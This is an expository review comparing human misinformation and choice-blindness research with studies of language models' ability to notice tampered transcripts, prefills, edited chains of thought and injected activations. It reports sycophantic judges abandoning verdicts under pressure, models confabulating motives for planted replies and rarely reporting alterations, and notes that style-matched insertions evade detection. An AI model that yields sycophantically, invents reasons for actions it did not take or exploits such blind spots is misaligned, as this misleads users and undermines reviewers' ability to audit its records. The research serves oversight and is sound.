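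This is hard to classify as confabulation or not, because the user had asked for arguments in favour of A, and a model trained to be helpful may supply them whatever the transcript shows. Unlike Loftus and colleagues, who later asked their witnesses about the original event, Wu did not ask his judges afterwards which answer they had originally chosen.

Wu tested how easily the judges give way to open pressure. The user wrote that the other answer was much better and that the judge should reconsider, without misstating the judge's choice. The median judge gave up its choice in 91.4 percent of trials. This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error had put a false attribution in the pressure message for the other two. Most of these judges had just shown that they could find their earlier choice in the transcript and defend it against a calm misstatement, so Wu attributes the change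 to sycophancy rather than to losing track of what they chose.

Some of that yielding is defensible. If two people each pick the better answer three times out of four, as the agreement figures for this dataset suggest, and they disagree about a pair, each is equally likely to be right. A judge that treated the user as its equal could reasonably give way about half the time, but nine times out of ten is well above that. Anyone who wants to overturn a judge's verdict also has little reason to lie about what the verdict was, since plain disagreement works better.

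### Self-monitoring or reading

To find out how the judges caught false attributions, Wu had them give only a letter in their first reply, without reasons. Four of the fifteen judges then accepted significantly more false attributions, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. One judge accepted fewer, and six still caught nearly all of them.

Wu concludes that the judges that got worse had been comparing the user's claim with the wording of their own reasons, and that the six that held steady reread the two answers. He calls the first method shallow text matching and contrasts it with genuine self-monitoring.

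The experiment does not fully support this account. The letter was still in the transcript, so a model could have found the mismatch by matching text alone, comparing the B in its own reply with the A in the user's message. DeepSeek-R1 still went along half the time. Perhaps a single letter is easier to overlook, or perhaps a model goes along more readily when doing so does not contradict a paragraph of its own argument. Wu had also removed the chain of thought of the reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, so the transcript did not show how they had reached the letter. Re-reading the two answers does not reveal which one the model picked either, because the model can only judge them again and infer that it would have judged the same way before. An experiment that separated the two methods would have to delete the letter as well.

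Another experiment tested whether a model has any choice to monitor apart from the written one. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. When later asked which option it was, the models spread their answers across all ten. When a line in the context window stated that the secret choice was number 8, they put about 99.9 percent of their answer probability on number 8. The researchers also had a model pick an option by random sampling and wrote the pick into the history. Its later answers matched that pick in about 99 percent of cases. The models had made no choice when told to and took their answers from the written record, though the paper notes that this does not prove models incapable of keeping a hidden choice.

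If the same holds for Wu's judges, they catch a false attribution by reading the transcript correctly. That is enough when the transcript is accurate, but it means the nine good scores are no evidence that those models would notice if someone had changed the transcript.

Wu also reports that judges accepted more false attributions when their preference was weak, as people do. His measure of strength is doubtful, though, because he counted a preference as strong if it agreed with the human label in the dataset and weak otherwise. A model can be sure of a choice that people disagree with, and people often disagree with each other about these pairs.

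### Loyalty to an answer labelled as one's own

A better measure of a model's certainty is the probability it gives to each possible answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this measure with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma to choose between two latitudes for a city and recorded its confidence. They then either told it the answer of a fictitious second model with a given accuracy or withheld that answer, and asked it to choose again. In half of the conditions Gemma could see its own first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx". Researchers can't hide a human participant's first answer in this way, because people remember what they said.

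Gemma changed its first answer much less often when that answer was visible to it. This is a choice-supportive bias, a tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it. In one variation, the researchers invented the cities and put all 400 latitudes in the context window. In another, they used the ordinary procedure but told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. The table shows how often Gemma changed the first answer.

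| Procedure | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Answer labelled as its own, real cities | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Answer labelled as its own, invented cities | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Answer credited to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

The version with invented cities rules out one simple explanation, that text in the context window outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. All the relevant information there was in the context window, and the bias was about as strong. The bias disappeared when the label changed. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a drive for self-consistency.

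Since the developer's program supplies the label, a developer might be able to make the model stick just as firmly to an answer it never gave. One of the team's experiments comes close to testing this. Gemma had to say which of two two-digit numbers was even, which it could do without error, and the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the planted answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its real answers. So it did not blindly repeat the answer attributed to it, but it kept an obvious error about a quarter of the time. These averages include trials with advice from the fictitious model, and that advice may sometimes have supported the error. Gemma would presumably keep a planted answer more often on a harder question, because it would be less able to recognize the error.

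The same experiments help to explain why Wu's judges gave way so easily to disagreement. Suppose a model has confidence c in its answer, and an adviser who is right with probability a picks the other option. By Bayes' rule the model's confidence should fall to

c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

With c = 0.8 and a = 0.7, the result is 0.63, so the model should become less sure but keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under the rule. In this example, a drop that large would take confidence from 0.8 to about 0.37, and the model would switch answers. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence only about 10 percent more than it should have.

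Without any advice, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. Opposing advice led it to change 39.2 percent of visible answers and 85 percent of hidden ones. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see them. When an LLM judge reviews a case a second time and can see its first verdict, the second review is therefore not an independent check on the first.

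### When the transcript itself is false

In Wang and colleagues' prefill experiments, the false record was the transcript. They needed preferences stable enough that a reversal would be noticeable, so they wrote 1,527 trivial questions, such as whether to grow tomatoes or herbs on a balcony, and asked the models each one in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. Eight models had enough stable preferences for the main test.

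The researchers then inserted text that argued for the option the model did not prefer. They presented it as unfinished reasoning, as roughly the first 25 words of the answer, or as a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final choice. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had written all the earlier text, and allowed only "me" or "not me" as an answer. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5.

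| Place of the inserted text | Identified as foreign | Identified but followed | Resisted without identifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Claude never disowned text that it had really written, so the question alone did not cause it to disown text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified more of the insertions (89 percent of those in its reasoning and 66 percent of those at the start of an answer), with a few false alarms. Four of the eight models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) identified almost none.

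Detecting an insertion and resisting its influence often did not go together. When the inserted words opened its answer, Claude usually continued in the same direction even if it later identified them as foreign, perhaps because it had to finish a sentence it had not started. After an invented earlier reply, it could start a new answer, and it often returned to its real preference while still accepting the reply as its own.

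That invented reply is also the closest match to a doctored chat history, and Claude identified only 9 percent of such replies. Inventing a reply is the only one of the three methods that still works on Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation, because those models reject an unfinished last message.

How much a model detects depends heavily on the question. When Claude Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it caught up to 95 percent of the insertions in its reasoning. For invented earlier replies, its balanced accuracy rose from near 50 percent, the score for guessing, to around 70 percent when it could reason or the question explained how prefills work. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of foreign texts that a model flags and the share of genuine texts that it clears. Claude detected less in every condition when the question asked whether it had written every word but did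 not mention tampering. Some experiments give the model a stronger hint. For example, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) told Llama-3.1-70B that there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the start of its answer.

Models hardly ever object to a replaced reply when they are not asked about it. In a separate test with 14 models, Wang and colleagues replaced replies in existing conversations and asked the models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked that a reply was not theirs, and they did so rarely. In choice blindness terms, concurrent detection is close to zero, while retrospective detection can be high. As with people, a model may register the mismatch without reporting it, so other researchers have looked for a response in its internal activity.

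Some of the replies in which Claude resisted the inserted text without identifying it resemble the explanations people give for a swapped photograph. In one case the researchers had inserted a reply in favour of open-plan offices. Asked for a final choice, Claude preferred a private nook and added, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially." It had supplied a motive for an answer it never gave. Unlike Johansson's participants, who defended the choice they were handed, Claude rejected the choice but accepted that it had made it.

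The pattern was stronger when the team repeated the test with 331 higher-stakes items about ethics and traits such as power-seeking. Claude resisted inserted reasoning 86.8 percent of the time, up from 48.7 percent, but its balanced accuracy in identifying the inserted text fell from 67.2 to 52.7 percent, barely better than guessing. In one case, the inserted reply called it immoral to wake a niece for school. Claude reversed the verdict but treated the reply as its own, describing its "first response" as absurd overthinking. So if a safety researcher plants misconduct in a transcript and the model rejects it, the researcher cannot conclude that the model recognized it as planted.

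### What gives an inserted text away

Wang and colleagues tested the effects of style and opinion separately. They had other models reword the inserted texts without changing the argument, and they inserted texts that argued for the model's real preference. For Claude Opus 4.5, another model's style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, and an opinion contrary to its own multiplied them by 1.7. If Claude had a 20 percent chance of detecting an inserted text in its own style, rewording the text would raise the chance to about 54 percent, and reversing the opinion would raise it to about 30 percent.

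Unlike detection, Claude's resistance depended on the opinion in the text and hardly at all on its style. A contrary opinion made the odds that Claude would move away from the text 32 times higher. Claude could therefore return to its usual answer without judging who wrote the text. In Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, detection depended on the opinion, and style had no measurable effect on it.

Claude relied on style to detect insertions, so it rarely caught good imitations. When the researchers used five of Claude's own answers as a guide for writing the insertions, its detection rates fell from 34, 35 and 9 percent to 6, 0 and 0 percent. They also rewrote texts in pirate dialect. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 93 percent of these, but DeepSeek V3 accepted as its own practically all of the 2,076 pirate texts it was given.

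*AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of self-knowledge in models, calls this kind of self-recognition "amnesic authorship attribution" because it relies on statistical regularities in the text instead of recall. The model infers the text's origin from its qualities, much as people infer the origin of a memory according to the source monitoring account. However, people also have some memory of the event to examine, whereas a model has only the text and its own general tendencies.

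A model's account of how it detected inserted text may also be unreliable. When Claude Opus 4.5 explained why it judged inserted reasoning to be foreign, it cited the text's structure in 97 percent of cases, usually a visible tag that marks a block of thinking. But the genuine reply that the researchers print for comparison starts with the same tag, and Claude did not disown genuine replies when it answered without reasoning, so the tag may not be how it recognized the insertions.

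Longer records of work offer more misleading cues. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs for coding agents to fix, Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a fix as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of its own successful fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished its own coding work from other models' fairly well but was near chance on ordinary chats, and GPT-5.2 did the reverse. Some of the apparent skill was accidental, because the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence. An agent's answer about whether it made a particular code change should therefore not be treated as an audit.

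Claude Opus 4.5 also disowned 88 percent of transcripts in which an assistant behaved very badly. This figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had no transcripts of Claude itself behaving that way, and it might have disowned those too.

The test with replaced replies in existing conversations is the fairest comparison, since every model saw the same conversations and the same kinds of replacement. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a score of 0.80, which means it has an 80 percent chance of finding a randomly chosen replaced reply more suspicious than a randomly chosen original one. This is a real ability to detect replacements, but it would be a weak safeguard on its own.

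### Edited chains of thought

Tone can give away inserted text about a matter of taste, such as a preference for herbs over tomatoes, but reasoning about a physics problem leaves less room for personality. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected chains of thought that four open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3) had produced on science, mathematics and general knowledge questions, and changed half of them. The changes included paraphrasing the text, inserting an irrelevant sentence, deleting the last half, and replacing the whole chain of thought with another model's.

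Models that were not told their reasoning might have been changed did not comment on the alterations and detected them at chance rates. Models that were alerted usually did only slightly better, and often the difference was not significant. Even when the researchers removed half of the reasoning, most results on two of the three question sets were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The models did no better when they could note suspicions while working on the problem.

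The team then gave each model another model's reasoning, some of it altered, and told it that the reasoning came from another model. A model with special knowledge of how it reasons should detect changes to its own work more easily. On the general knowledge questions, no model was significantly better at detecting changes to its own reasoning, and two of the four scored slightly higher on other models' reasoning. That set had 200 questions, so the test could easily miss a difference of less than about ten percentage points, and the models may still have a small advantage on their own reasoning.

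Napa and colleagues also told the models that a single step had changed and asked them to find it. The models rarely found a deleted or paraphrased step, with success rates in the low single digits, but they located an inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest between 42.5 and 89.5 percent of the time. When the inserted sentence was instead relevant to the problem but did not follow from the previous step, detection fell below chance. The successes look like ordinary proofreading. For example, Kimi once noticed that its reasoning went through the answer options in order but skipped option H.

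These results conflict less with those for Claude than they first seem to, because the open models in the prefill experiments also detected almost nothing unless the style was grotesque. Napa and colleagues suspect that the leading closed models would do best at their task, but the companies that make them do not let outsiders insert text into the hidden reasoning. For now, the finding should reassure researchers who edit reasoning to study open models, but it also suggests that such models are unlikely to report tampering.

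Studies disagree on whether models recognise their own writing. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes that two studies by Panickssery and others found recognition above chance, whereas Bai and colleagues tested ten models in 2025 and found that they consistently failed. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), which includes newer models such as Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, may help to explain the disagreement. Of its 25 models, seven recognised their own messages and the others did not. All seven carried an internal trace that the paper calls a self-index, and no model without the trace recognised its messages. Eight models that lacked the trace could reason before answering, but they still claimed at most 8 percent of their own messages. Size alone did not determine which models had the trace, since two small models had it throughout and five larger ones had none. An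 average over many models would hide this split, and one model's result is a poor predictor of another's.

### False claims about the world

Most research on misinformation and language models concerns facts about the world, where a false statement competes with what the model learned in training. In an early study inspired by the misinformation effect, *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT texts that made false claims, such as that water is highly toxic. Its accuracy on direct questions fell from over 95 percent to 32.9 percent. On questions linked to the claim only through several steps, such as whether life began in water, it fell to 53.3 percent. The same claim misled the model more when written as a research paper than as a Twitter post, much as witnesses give more weight to a source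 that seems knowledgeable.

Bian and colleagues also compared the effects of putting a false text in the context window and training on false texts. One false text in context cut the average accuracy of Alpaca, a small open model, from 81.1 to 39.4 percent. Training all of its weights on 1,846 such texts cut accuracy only to 67.5 percent.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, repeated the test on a much larger scale with MisBench, a collection of over ten million false passages. They selected questions that a model answered correctly unaided, then gave it one false passage and asked again. Every model kept its correct answer less than 20 percent of the time. When the models were given a true passage beside the false one, they answered correctly much more often and generally favoured the passage that agreed with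 their original answer.

Nine of Wu's judges rejected at least 98.5 percent of false claims about their own choices, whereas Claude identified few of the invented earlier replies. Wu's judges were partly different and newer models, so the figures do not measure the same ability. The tests also differed in what the models could check. Wu's false attribution appeared a few lines below the verdict it misstated, so the judge only had to compare two pieces of text, as with MisBench's paired passages. A model has to check an invented earlier reply against knowledge in its weights, as it does with a single false passage.

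Models can often recognise a false passage when asked. In MisBench, GPT-4o labelled as misinformation 91 percent of the passages that contained a simple error about a fact it knew. Other scores in this part of the benchmark are suspect, because a three-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 73 percent and the seven-billion-parameter version only 14. The test counted only how many false passages a model flagged, so a model that tended to call everything misinformation would score well.

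A model that gives a wrong answer after reading a false passage may not have been deceived. Companies train models to use the documents a user supplies, so the model may treat the question as a request for the passage's answer. Lindsay and Johnson's yes/no test had the same ambiguity. Peng and colleagues asked models whether a passage was false and, separately, what the answer to a question was. They did not ask for both the passage's answer and the model's own, which would show whether a model that repeats a false claim can still give the true one.

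## Measurements inside models whose output was altered

Most models don't mention it when somebody replaces one of their replies, but that doesn't show whether the change affected them. In people, researchers have looked for such an effect by measuring pupil width. In a language model, they can record every number it computes between reading a text and writing the next word, and change some of those numbers to see what effect that has.

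### Activations, concept vectors and surprisal

A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every layer, it represents the token as a list of numbers called activations, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Unlike the model's weights, these activations depend on the text, both the token itself and the tokens before it.

A concept vector is a list of the same length that stands for an idea. To make one for bread, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. The difference is roughly specific to bread. Researchers can add this vector to the activations at a chosen layer while the model processes something else, without changing the text in the context window.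 They call this concept injection.

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word was to the model. If the model gave the word a probability p, its surprisal is

s = −ln p

in units called nats. A word the model was certain of has a surprisal of zero. Suppose an LLM judge is about to name the better of two answers and gives "B" a probability of 90 percent and "A" 10 percent. "B" then has a surprisal of 0.11 and "A" of 2.30, so if somebody changes the verdict from B to A, the new letter stands out. If the judge had given each letter 50 percent, both would have a surprisal of 0.69, and the change would leave no trace of this kind.

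A model with no memory of its reply can therefore still have something to check the reply against. When a developer's program resends an edited conversation, the model reprocesses everything before the reply and once more forms an expectation of what comes next. That expectation indicates which answer the model was likely to give, but not which one it gave.

### Making a model claim a word it did not choose

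Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models use such expectations to judge their own replies. His experiment, published in 2025, asks a model to read a line such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and immediately say which word comes to mind. He then fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident. Claude normally says it was an accident.

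Lindsey then repeats the conversation, but adds the concept vector for bread to the activations while the model processes the line. The transcript is identical, but the model now says more often that it meant to say "bread", and it invents a reason why the word came to mind. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 confidently gave a plausible reason. In another, its explanation was so bizarre that the model backed away from the claim.

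Lindsey used 50 random pairs of line and word, varied the layer and strength of the injection, and had another model judge whether each reply claimed the word or disowned it. Injecting the concept of another random word did not have the same effect, so the disturbance alone did not make the model claim the word. Injecting the concept of bread afterwards, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, did not work either. The concept had to be in place before the word appeared. Lindsey also checked whether the injection had simply overwritten the line by testing whether the model could still copy it out during an injection, and at moderate strengths it could.

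The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine released models Lindsey tested. Many of the others showed it to some degree, but those results could be due to chance. Lindsey compared the models on their best result across all layers and strengths, and with 50 pairs, at least one of that many settings will often show a small effect even if there is none.

A model could judge whether it meant a word by rereading the line and working out what it would have said, or by consulting the activations in which it had already predicted its answer, which Lindsey calls its prior intentions. The injection changed earlier activations and the verdict changed with them, so the model was not relying on the wording alone. But the injection may also have changed how the model interpreted the line. If bread was mixed into the representation of a line about a clock, a model that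 worked out its answer afresh from that representation might well produce "bread" and so accept the word too. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between the two methods.

The invented reasons resemble those that people gave for choosing a swapped photograph. The false evidence was a card showing the wrong photograph in Johansson's experiment, and altered activations that misrepresented what the model had been about to output in Lindsey's. Given those activations, "I meant to say bread" is a reasonable conclusion, and only the explanation of why is made up.

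*From Simulation to Enaction*, which Lindsey co-wrote, describes a related test on Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then to report whether somebody else had written the start of its answer. As a model writes, it stores some of its computations for earlier tokens and reuses them. When the researchers replaced the stored computations for the user's request with those for a request to describe haggis, Llama wrongly reported that somebody else had written the start of an answer it had chosen freely. They could produce this error in all eight subject areas they tried.

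The reverse also worked. When the researchers had really supplied the opening words, Llama gave a probability of 56 to 99 percent to the verdict that they had done so. After they replaced the stored request with one that matched those words, the probability fell below 1 percent in four of the five areas tested. The replacement worked when they made it after Llama had finished its answer, just before the verdict, so the model apparently makes the comparison only when it has to report on it. It may not be comparing the answer with what it had intended, because the stored computations also represent the question, and an answer about pizza is a poor fit for a request to describe haggis regardless of intention.

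### One word replaced throughout an answer

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered answers while models were still writing them. Whenever a model wrote "the", his program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from the altered text. He asked each of 19 open models 100 simple factual questions, and repeated every question with 100 replacement words and with the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for a false memory that many people share.

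Cetoli measured the average surprisal of the eight tokens after each swap and compared it with the average for the same model's unaltered answer. Surprisal was higher after the swap in all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54 nats. The largest increase means that the model typically gave the tokens it wrote after a swap 58 percent (e^−0.54) of the probability it gave those in its unaltered answer.

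Three other language models then judged the replies by majority vote. In fewer than 0.1 percent of replies, the tested model stated that a word had been replaced. The judges also recorded whether the tested model remarked on the odd word at all, and whether its reply derailed, meaning that it became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the word. The table shows five of the 19 models.

| Model | Rise in surprisal (nats) | Remarked on the odd word | Stated that a word was replaced | Derailed |
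|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% | 0.0% | 97% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% | 0.0% | 82% |
| Phi-4 | 0.30 | 1% | 0.0% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% | 1.3% | 76% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.06 | 1% | 0.0% | 79% |

A large rise in surprisal did not make a model more likely to comment on the odd word. Models that did comment usually gave an innocent explanation. Gemma 3 27B said "scarf" had been an attempt to be playful. Qwen2.5-72B apologised for having written "rowboat" and claimed it had meant to say "That's all!", while Qwen2.5-14B attributed "doormat" to a typing error in the user's question. Other models corrected the error without explaining it. One swap led Gemma 4 31B to call the capital of Australia "Canoeberra", which it then corrected to Canberra. The phrase "Mandela effect", a possible hint, increased derailment by 11 percentage points and remarks about the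 odd word by six.

The 0.1 percent figure is not comparable with detection rates for people, because Johansson and colleagues counted any sign of suspicion. The comparable figure for the models is the share that remarked on the odd word, about 16 percent overall. This is close to the 13 percent found with photographs, but the similarity means little, because "scarf" in place of "the" is far more conspicuous than one face in place of another.

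The procedure also made it hard for a model to report the swap. At least 62 percent of each model's replies derailed, and a model can't explain the swap if it can no longer write a coherent sentence. When Qwen2.5-32B tried to name the replaced word, the program altered that too, producing "Lantern is replaced with lantern". Cetoli tested only models small enough to run on a single graphics card, some of them compressed, and didn't adjust the prompts to switch on their reasoning modes. A leading model that could reason before answering might do much better. The judges were also language models, and there was no human-labelled sample to check them against.

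The rise in surprisal is weak evidence that a model detected tampering, because a nonsensical word makes the next words harder to predict no matter who wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* measured how uncertain Llama became after unexpectedly surprising words. The relation between surprise and later uncertainty was about as strong in a version not yet trained as an assistant, reading ordinary web pages. To isolate a response to tampering, Cetoli would have to show a model the same garbled text as someone else's writing and see whether its surprisal rose less.

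There is better evidence that models process their own text differently. *From Simulation to Enaction* tested five assistant models on their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model was more certain of the next word when reading its own answers than any other model's. The difference was absent in the smallest models, with about two billion parameters, and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. Llama showed no such difference before it was trained as an assistant. The certainty of these trained models therefore depends on whether the text is their own, even when no one asks them about it.

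### What a "yes" is worth

Much of the debate about whether models can observe their own activations concerns another of Lindsey's tests. He told models that he could inject "thoughts" into them and would do so in half the trials, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

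A model could say "yes" here without detecting the injection, if the injection makes "yes" a more likely answer to every question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found this in Llama 3.1 8B. With strong injections at the first layer, the model appeared to detect them with 97.3 percent accuracy. But the same injections pushed it towards "yes" almost as much when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts towards "yes" on the two questions had a correlation of 0.999.

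The accuracy figure was also misleading because Hahami and colleagues counted any shift towards "yes" as a detection, even when "no" remained the more likely answer. At the setting with 97.3 percent accuracy, the average shift corresponds to a rise in the probability of "yes" from about 2 to 32 percent.

When the researchers removed the bias by asking which of ten sentences they had disturbed, the same small model was right up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It did well only when they injected the concept in the first few layers. A bias towards "yes" cannot produce this result, so the criticism applies more to the yes-or-no question than to the idea that models respond to changes in their activations.

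Lindsey had run a similar control with 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to them more often. His experiment with planted words also compared injecting the matching concept with injecting a random one. A general push towards "yes" should have made the model equally likely to say it had meant the word in both cases, but the random concept did not work as well.

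But unrelated questions may be too easy a control. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test for injected thoughts on two of the largest open models and added questions closer to the original. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that they had. Even at a layer where this problem was small, Qwen3-235B said 29 percent of the time that it felt as if it had hands, and 16.3 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said more often than either of these that it had an injected thought, so some detection remained after these controls.

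The models were much worse at identifying the injected thought. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8 percent of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people can tell that something has affected them but make up what it was.

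In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can tell a disturbance in their activations from one in the prompt. In some trials they left the activations alone and began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain subject. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these trials as injected thoughts. Even when the researchers added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, the models couldn't distinguish altered activations from altered prompts. Eyewitness researchers would call this a failure of source monitoring. A reviewer who asks a model whether its output was tampered with may therefore get a "yes" that means only that something in the conversation was odd.

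### Registering a change without reporting it

A model's activations can contain information that the model cannot yet use. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences as OLMo 3 32B read them. They then compared how often the disturbed sentence was correctly identified by the model and by a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model was right 11.1 percent of the time, no better than guessing. By the end of basic training, before anyone had taught it to behave as an assistant, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time.

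The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model had none. A probe also scored 37.2 percent on an untrained network with random weights. A disturbance spreads through the later calculations of any such network, trained or not, so finding its trace does not show that the model has noticed anything. The trace is more like a person's pupils widening after a photograph is swapped than like the person knowing about the swap.

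Some models show internal signs of an injection but still don't report it. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which their two models denied an injection. In the middle layers, "yes" was often 10 to 1,000 times as likely relative to "no" as in trials without an injection, but later layers suppressed it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a possible cause in Gemma 3 27B, where certain internal features produce "no" unless a disturbance switches them off. Disabling the internal direction behind the model's refusals raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 percent. The researchers suspect that training models to deny having thoughts also teaches them to deny injected ones.

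This looks like the behavior of people who noticed swapped photographs but said nothing. Most of them kept quiet because they thought the swap was part of the experiment. It is not known whether anything similar happens in Gemma, where a habit from training may simply outweigh a weak signal.

In Llama, the signal that accompanies surprising text appears to be separate from the verdict on a prefill. *From Simulation to Enaction* split the effect of replacing computations into a part that lay along the model's internal measures of surprise and uncertainty and a part that did not. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the second reproduced the whole effect. A model can thus react while reading a sentence it did not write, then judge that sentence by other means when asked. The same may be true of people, but researchers cannot separate the two processes in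 a person by editing one of them.

Accurate reports can have different causes too. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a single number passed a threshold, and would often be right without monitoring anything as its own state. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced ten open models to begin harmful answers, then asked them Lindsey's question about accidents. The models claimed an average of 25.3 percent of these answers as intended. When the researchers disabled refusal in six of the models, the gap between how often they claimed forced answers and how often they claimed their own almost disappeared. Much of what had looked like recall of an intention was refusal of harmful content, which would not help a reviewer detect a planted answer that is harmless but wrong.

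## Trials of warnings, source questions and other protections

Models rarely flag that somebody has altered their record, so the people who rely on them need other protections. Psychologists have tried to protect witnesses by warning them that something they read may be false, training them to ask where a memory came from, or having them recall the event before anyone misleads them about it. Each method has worked in some experiments, but warnings and training did worst when the false information was about a person's own earlier answer, which is the kind of error a faulty review log would contain.

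### Warnings just before the test

A post-warning tells people, after exposure, that some of the information they received may have been false. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined the results of 25 papers in which people received a post-warning immediately before the memory test. It left out earlier warnings, partly because investigators seldom know in advance that a witness is about to hear something false. An earlier warning could also change how carefully people read or rehearse the false text, but one given just before the test can only affect what they retrieve and report.

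Blank and Launay measured the misinformation effect with an odds ratio. If 80 percent of control answers are right, the odds of a right answer are 4 to 1. If 60 percent of misled answers are right, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the ratio between them is 2.67. A ratio of 1 means no effect. In studies that compared warned and unwarned people, the ratio was 3.40 without a warning and 1.47 with one. Blank and Launay describe this as a reduction to 43 percent of the original size. That figure understates how well the warnings worked, because even a warning that eliminated the effect would leave 29 percent (1 divided by 3.40). The shares of correct answers are easier to interpret.

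| | Details the text got wrong | Other details | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 51.5% | 74.7% | 23.2 points |
| Warning | 63.3% | 71.4% | 8.1 points |

Warnings removed about two thirds of the gap. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* also finds that warnings given after the misinformation reduce its effect. These warnings do not usually reveal the right answer, so many of the people they helped must still have remembered the original detail. On a test with only two options, people can find the correct answer just by rejecting the planted one, but few of the studies used such a test.

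Only part of the improvement is real protection. The gap shrank by 15.1 points, 11.8 from better memory for the falsified details and 3.3 from worse memory for the others. *O, what a tangled web we weave*, a study of political news, calls this loss the tainted truth effect, in which a warning leads people to distrust and discard accurate information too. The loss was not statistically significant across Blank and Launay's studies. However, *Trained but still tricked* (Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Szpitalak and others in which people who had read nothing false answered fewer questions correctly if they were warned.

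Even a small loss matters when most of a text is true. If a share f of the details in a summary is false, and the averages in the table apply, a warning changes the reader's overall accuracy by

11.8f − 3.3(1 − f)

percentage points. This is positive only if more than about 22 percent of the details are false. If one detail in 20 is false, accuracy falls by about 2.5 points. The true loss may be zero, and accepting a false detail can do more harm than doubting a true one, so the calculation is not a case against warnings in general. But it is a reason not to print the same warning on every AI summary, whatever its quality.

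### What a warning should include

Post-warnings vary in how much they reveal. The vaguest warnings mention only that a report may contain errors, for example because the police cadet who wrote it was inexperienced. Others state that the report does contain errors, or that none of its answers to the test questions is right, as in Lindsay's 1990 experiment. The most specific warnings identify the false detail. In a 1993 study, Wright told participants that the woman in the slides had not eaten any cereal with her breakfast, and the misinformation effect almost disappeared.

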